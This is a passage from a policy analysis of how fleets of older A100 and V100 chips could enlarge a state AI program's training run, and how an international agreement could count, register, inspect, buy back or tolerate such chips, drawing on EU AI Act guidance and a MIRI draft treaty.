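In the example, the main run and rollout generation happen at the same time, but in practice the program can't generate rollouts from a new model until it has pretrained it. Suppose 8,000 H100s pretrain a model for 50 days and then spend 50 days almost entirely on rollouts. The A100s have no rollouts to generate during pretraining. During the rollout period they add the equivalent of 4,000 H100s, which shortens that period to about 33 days. The whole program then takes 83 days instead of 100, which makes it about 20% faster rather than twice as fast.

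The gain is larger if the program has other work for the A100s during pretraining, such as generating synthetic data or reinforcement learning on an earlier model. A company that trains one model after another usually has such work, but a state making a single attempt may not.

A shortage of good training text can also limit the gain. Doubling the number of chips doubles the operations performed in the same time, which allows a larger model, more text or both. If the developer splits the increase evenly, the model and the amount of text each grow by about 41%. A developer without enough good text would have to generate the rest, which adds to the inference work.

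A larger model also makes each rollout slower. If the cost of generation rises in proportion to the number of weights, the A100s no longer cover all of it, and some H100s have to stay on generation. Let *x* be the growth factor of the main run. The model grows by a factor of √*x*, so generation takes 4,000√*x* H100s' worth of work, of which the A100s do 4,000. The main run gets the rest of the 8,000 H100s, so

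4,000*x* = 8,000 − (4,000√*x* − 4,000), or *x* + √*x* = 3

The solution is *x* ≈ 1.7. The main run grows by 70% instead of 100%.

The effect of staffing is harder to put in a formula. Running two generations of chips and adapting software to the older one takes engineers who could be working on the main run. Freed H100s could also go to experiments, but only if the program has researchers with ideas worth testing. A program that copies published methods needs fewer experiments, and Denain and Wu expect such followers to spend more of their compute on final runs, although their data from three companies are inconclusive. The old fleet would then help less. With 7,000 H100s on the main run, 2,500 on generation and 500 on experiments, the A100s would enlarge the run by only 36%.

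### What a doubled run is worth

Doubling compute does not double a model's capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small differences in compute tend to go with small differences in performance. Frontier training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so doubling a run's compute is equivalent to five to six months of that growth, and the 30% gain from 10,000 V100s is equivalent to about two months.

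The example program is also small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 170 times as many as this program. At 25% of peak speed, 8,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. This is about a thirtieth of the figure that Epoch AI's decentralized-training article implies for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of at the time. The 10,000 A100s could double the size of the program's main run, but it would still be far smaller than frontier runs.

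Larger clusters also lose more time to failures. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper assumes that each chip is interrupted once a year, so a run on 4,000 chips is interrupted every 2.2 hours on average and a run on 8,000 every 1.1 hours. The loss is probably small at this size, because in the paper's model a conventional run on 150,000 chips still does useful work 72% of the time, or 88% if it can continue on fewer chips after a failure. At 2.4 million chips, these figures fall to 18% and 40%.

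## Counting and checking older chips under an agreement

In the worked example, 10,000 A100s let a small program double its main run. An agreement that limits frontier training therefore needs a policy on old chips. It has to define which work counts toward the limit and which chips are monitored, and inspectors need evidence that an old fleet is doing the work its owner declared.

### Which work counts toward a limit

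The European Union has had to decide which computing work counts under its AI Act. A developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train generally has to assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The Act counts "cumulative" computation but does not list everything that belongs in the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail on what to include. They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

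Developers should generally count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data that the public cannot access, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data.

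The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study by outside experts that draws the line differently. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, propose counting any computation for which the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create inputs that depend on the current state of that model?

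Rollouts count because the model in training generates them, and they would be much less useful for training a different model. Ordinary synthetic data does not count, because other developers could reuse it. Erben and colleagues add that the computation behind synthetic data is hard to estimate. Two similar examples can take very different amounts, since one developer may keep the best of 10 responses and another the best of 100. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission kept it in.

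| Supporting job | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Synthetic data, private | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if others could reuse it |
| Synthetic data, public | Does not count | Does not count |
| Data filtering | Not listed, but the general rule suggests it counts | Counts only if the selection depends on the current model |
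| Evaluation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Exploratory experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of small items, provided that these items together make up less than 20% of the total. The authority could still ask for a detailed account of any small item and add that item to the total.

### Operations and chip time

A training run's compute total can depend heavily on whether it includes the compute used to generate training data. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It searched through possible continuations to choose each move, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only weight updates would therefore have missed 99.8% of the total. The proposal by Erben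 and colleagues counts all of it, because the moves were useful mainly for training the version of the program that produced them.

The split between generation and training is much more even for language models because they usually generate each token without a search. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so generation is about a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every token once. In the Commission's example, where the developer keeps one sample in ten, generation takes 20 operations per weight for every token kept, or 77% of the total.

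Counting operations still understates how much hardware is used to generate tokens, because decoding runs far below a chip's peak speed. In the worked example, 10,000 A100s running at 10% of their peak speed for 100 days would perform about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, while the main run on 8,000 H100s would perform 1.7 × 10^25 in the same time. The A100s would account for only 14% of the combined total, although they made it possible to double the main run. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so an analyst could learn almost nothing from a declared total about whether the A100s had taken part.

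An agreement could ask for more useful figures, such as chip-hours for each job, broken down by type of chip. Developers already need most of this information for one of the Commission's two methods of estimating computation. That method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilization, while the other starts from the number of weights and training tokens. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates, partly because a large gap between them could reveal missing work. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for the 23 models they compared.

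The EU rules apply to companies that sell models in Europe. A hidden state program would not report its totals, so an agreement between states also has to control the chips.

### How many old chips make a monitored cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but not synthetic data generation, which updates no weights, so the treaty would rely on chip monitoring to cover that.

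The draft agreement would require states to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspection. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either arithmetic speed (15,824 TFLOPS, at 989 TFLOPS per H100) or memory size (1,280 GB). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job over a network. The last condition matters for supporting jobs because they need much less communication than pretraining.

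The draft does not count memory bandwidth, the measure that best predicts decode speed. Sixteen H100s have 53,600 GB/s. The table shows how many old chips it takes to exceed the limit by each measure:

| Chip | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 51 | 27 | 17 |
| A100 (40 GB) | 51 | 35 | 33 |
| V100 (32 GB) | 127 | 60 | 41 |
| V100 (16 GB) | 127 | 60 | 81 |

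If chips were counted by arithmetic speed alone, a state could keep 50 A100s outside monitoring. Those chips would have almost twice the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s, the cluster that defines the limit, so they could generate rollouts faster. Counting by bandwidth would reduce the number to 26 for the 80 GB version. The draft's memory clause is stricter still and covers as few as 17 of these chips, or three ordinary eight-chip servers.

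MIRI included the memory clause to prevent illicit training spread over several sites, but the clause also suits generation. Adding bandwidth to the definition would therefore change little for most old chips. The exception is the 16 GB V100, which reaches the bandwidth limit at 60 chips and the memory limit at 81.

In notes on the draft, MIRI argues that operations per second matter more than a chip's other properties. This is reasonable for training, where counting operations may even overstate what old chips can do. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s training in an 8-bit format (FP8) at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The A100's matrix units don't support FP8, so 51 A100s at half their 16-bit peak would take about two weeks and four years to reach the same totals. The argument fails for generation, where the simplest solution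 is to use whichever measure gives the highest count.

A stricter definition also covers more lawful users. Cao and colleagues' cluster of 128 second-hand V100s would be just over the arithmetic limit, at 16.2 H100-equivalents. By bandwidth it would count as 34 H100s, but in their tests it matched about eight H100s on the smaller model and less than one on the larger. At the size of a research cluster, any simple formula will sometimes rate a chip at several times its actual performance.

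The choice of measure matters less for a fleet of thousands of chips, which exceeds the limit by every measure, but it still affects how inspectors rank sites. Ten thousand 80 GB A100s equal about 3,150 H100s by arithmetic speed, 6,100 by memory bandwidth and 10,000 by memory size, and a ranking based on arithmetic speed would place a site holding them too low.

### Finding and registering old chips

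Agreements can track new chips from the factory, but old ones have already been sold, and some have changed hands more than once. MIRI argues that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, whatever their share of the world's stock, in response to the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones.

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and submit a register of their chips, listing location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. "Type" should include memory size, since Nvidia sold the A100 with two different memory sizes.

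Under the clause on worn-out hardware, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission. This matters for older chips because a chip that one owner has written off can still be useful, as the cluster of second-hand V100s showed.

MIRI expects intelligence services to be able to locate data centers down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Old fleets should be easier to find than their H100-equivalent count suggests, because they use more electricity for the same computing power. With servers and cooling, 10,000 A100s draw about 8 megawatts, the same as 6,700 H100s, and 10,000 V100s draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,000 H100s.

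This helps only if the chips are in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips rather than buildings, partly because several modest sites can work on one model. For old chips, this means relying on sales records, mandatory reports, interviews with technicians and whistleblower protections.

### An old fleet that claims to serve customers

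Suppose a state registers 5,000 A100s and declares that they run a finished model for paying customers. This is plausible, since companies still rent A100s for lawful work. But most proposed checks aim to distinguish training from inference, and supporting jobs are also inference.

| Check | What it can show about the fleet | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Register, on-site count and cameras | How many chips there are, and that they stay in place | What they run |
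| Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | Whether the activity resembles inference or training | Whom the inference serves |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | That the fleet cannot efficiently join a large pretraining run | Whom the inference serves |
| Limits on memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed | The most text the fleet could process | What the text is for |
| Workload declarations | How the operator accounts for each chip-hour | Whether the account is true |
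| Recomputing samples | Whether the declared model produced the recorded output | Who used the output |
| Customer records and staff interviews | Who received the output | Whether the records and testimony are complete |
| Power-down | That the chips do no work | Nothing, but lawful use ends too |

Measuring power and traffic is less intrusive than reading the operator's data, but inspectors would probably need some access to code at the start. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors watch while the operator runs known workloads, record how the chips behave and use the recordings to recognize the same workloads later. An approved workload might be a particular model running in a given number format on a given number of chips. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready in less than two years, though they are unsure how much the recorded patterns would vary between clusters. Inspectors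 would need patterns recorded on A100s and V100s as well as on newer chips.

Scher and Thiergart expect the pattern to look much the same whatever the text is about, so questions about sports would resemble questions about cybersecurity. That protects customers' privacy, but the pattern also gives little indication of who wrote the questions. The check would therefore be good evidence that an old fleet is not training a model, but weak evidence that it is serving customers.

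Limits on links are simpler to inspect. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips keep fast connections to one another, but their connection to the outside is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limit, but no access to the code. Limits on communication hinder reinforcement learning less than pretraining, so inspectors need other evidence about what a fleet that can run rollouts is doing.

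The draft would also let inspectors restrict chips' memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed. Halving an A100's memory bandwidth would roughly halve its output of long texts for all users. A service with idle capacity might not need more chips, but a busy one would need about twice as many.

### Accounting for the hours

Workload declarations are useful when inspectors can test them. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors verify parts of it. The operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

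The analyst can convert the unaccounted-for time into the number of newer chips it could free from supporting jobs. If the operator of the 5,000 A100s could account for 90% of their time, the other 10% would equal 500 A100s working continuously. An A100 runs long rollouts at 0.6 of an H100's speed, so these could replace up to 300 H100s. To bring that below 100, the operator would have to account for about 97% of the time.

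A verifier could check a declaration by using a data center that both sides trust to recompute a random sample of the work. It would feed each recorded text to the declared model and see whether the model's probabilities fit the text. This takes little computing because the model doesn't generate any text. At the prefill speed estimated earlier, processing 300 answers of 8,000 tokens each with a model of 32 billion weights would take about 17 minutes of A100 time.

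The sample can be small if the verifier chooses it after the operator has fixed its records. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, a sample of *n* includes at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of the records were false, checking a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If 1% were false, checking a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. Both figures assume that the verifier can recognize a false record.

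Old chips make recognition harder, because an honest operator's A100 results would not exactly match a verifier's H100 results. The data center would need either a few chips of each old type running the same software, or a tolerance wide enough to allow for ordinary rounding differences. Scher and Thiergart also warn that creating the data center could take years of joint work, because each side would need to be confident that the hardware had no hidden vulnerabilities.

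Recomputation can also show which version of a model produced a text. A commercial service usually keeps the same weights for weeks or months, while a rollout pool receives new ones repeatedly during training. If samples from many days all matched one finished model, that would be good evidence that the chips were not generating rollouts. It would be weaker evidence that they were not generating synthetic data, since a finished model can also be used for that.

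Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, under which a cloud provider would identify anyone renting more than a certain amount of computing. The records could include the customer's owners and the purpose of the work, and providers already collect much of the relevant data for billing. Outside inspectors could compare a sample of accounts with payments and contact the firms. This would be a more direct test of whether the chips serve customers than any measurement of a chip. Erben and colleagues note, however, that such rules would need foreign cooperation because about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe.

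Interviews and whistleblowers could add to this evidence, because the staff who run a service know whether it has users. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective and cite strong precedents.

Built-in security could eventually replace some of these checks, but V100s and A100s would need extra hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe adding a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers, with a lead time of one to three years. This may be worthwhile for A100s that will stay in service but is harder to justify for V100s, whose software support is already being phased out. Until such devices are ready, MIRI proposes continuous inspection, or powering chips down where inspectors cannot get enough assurance.

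### Monitoring only large fleets

Inspecting every small cluster of old chips would be expensive and intrusive, so an agreement might allow more of them to go unmonitored. One possible limit is 500 A100s. At the speed and utilization assumed in the worked estimate, each A100 frees 0.4 of an H100, so 500 would free about 200 H100s, or 5% of the 4,000 in the example program's original main run. The equivalent limit for V100s would be about 1,700 chips, assuming a generous speed of 0.15 times that of an H100.

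These fleets come to roughly 160 and 215 H100-equivalents, at least ten times the draft's limit of 16. If supporting jobs were the only concern, the limit could therefore be much looser than MIRI proposes. The reason for the stricter limit is that older chips could also be used for training. If 500 A100s had fast links and ran at a quarter of their peak speed, they would reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in about ten months.

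A higher limit would exempt most universities and small companies, and inspectors could concentrate on the few sites that matter most. But a limit per site would not cap the total number of old chips, and supporting jobs can easily be split among small groups of them. So an agreement would also need a national ceiling on unmonitored old chips, based on registered sales and regular estimates of the remaining stock.

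MIRI suggests a related compromise that would bring the largest data centers under monitoring first. For example, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents could have 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 could have another 30 days. Most old fleets would come late in that sequence, which would give their owners more time to prepare but also leave more time for chips to disappear.

For smaller clusters that need monitoring, MIRI proposes moving the chips into a larger data center while the owners keep using them remotely. Many companies already rent computers that they use remotely. The move would be a greater burden for a laboratory that works with confidential data or needs the machine on site.

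### Retiring or buying back old chips

Destroying old chips would remove the need to inspect them. The draft includes a procedure for certifying their destruction, and MIRI points to precedents such as the 1922 naval treaty, which listed warships for scrapping by name. But MIRI prefers to keep existing chips in use under monitoring, because it thinks verification is feasible and doesn't think the extra safety from destroying them is clearly worth the loss.

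Scrapping 10,000 A100s would cost their owners up to $111 million a year in lost income, assuming the chips would otherwise work all year at the December 2025 rent of $1.35 an hour, less 8 cents an hour for electricity. The 4,000 H100s they could free in the worked example would rent for about $74 million a year. A buyback would cost more each year than the market value of the computing it denied to the program. That market value understates what the freed chips are worth to a state under an agreement, which may be unable to rent H100s at any price, but the comparison still favors monitoring A100s over scrapping them.

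V100s are better candidates for an exchange. On the smaller model in Cao and colleagues' tests, 10,000 V100s did the work of about 600 H100s, and at 0.15 times the speed of an H100 they would do the work of 1,500. An agreement could offer V100 owners remote use of 600 to 1,500 monitored H100s in return for their old chips. At $2.10 per H100 per hour, this would cost $11 million to $28 million a year, and the owners would save about $5 million in electricity by switching off the V100s. The agreement could let research groups keep small numbers of V100s if they need to repeat old experiments on the same hardware.

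Waiting for the old chips to fail would take much longer, since the second-hand V100s rarely needed replacing.

### Accepting the gap

The case for leaving old chips alone is that policing them is burdensome and prevents little. Even doubling a small program's main run equals only about half a year of growth at the frontier. Inspectors who spend their time on halls of V100s have less time to look for H100s. Lawful users would have to deal with paperwork and delays, give access to their code and, in some cases, move their machines, although few of them could ever contribute to a frontier model.

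The strength of this argument depends on where the agreement sets its limit on training. The table shows how long three fleets from the worked example would take to reach different limits at a quarter of their peak speed, assuming that the chips have fast links:

| Limit on operations | 4,000 H100s | 8,000 H100s, after A100s free half of them | 10,000 A100s training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 12 days | 6 days | 15 days |
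| 10^25 | 117 days | 59 days | 148 days |
| 10^26 | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 4.1 years |

If the limit is 10^26 operations, the program would need well over a year to break it even with the old fleet's help, so accepting the gap is reasonable. At 10^25, the old chips matter because they cut a run from four months to two. At 10^24, the freed H100s hardly matter, because 4,000 hidden H100s could break the limit in 12 days without help. The A100s are then a problem themselves, since they could break it almost as fast.

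A gap that is small now may also grow. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If the trend continued for another two years, 10,000 A100s could train a model that would take about 28,000 H100s with today's methods. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason, and an agreement without such restrictions would have to lower its chip limits over time.

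Registration is cheap enough to keep under any of these policies, and it is difficult to do later, after owners have resold or scattered their chips. A state that registers its A100s now but leaves most of them uninspected could still monitor them more closely if the limit on training were lowered.
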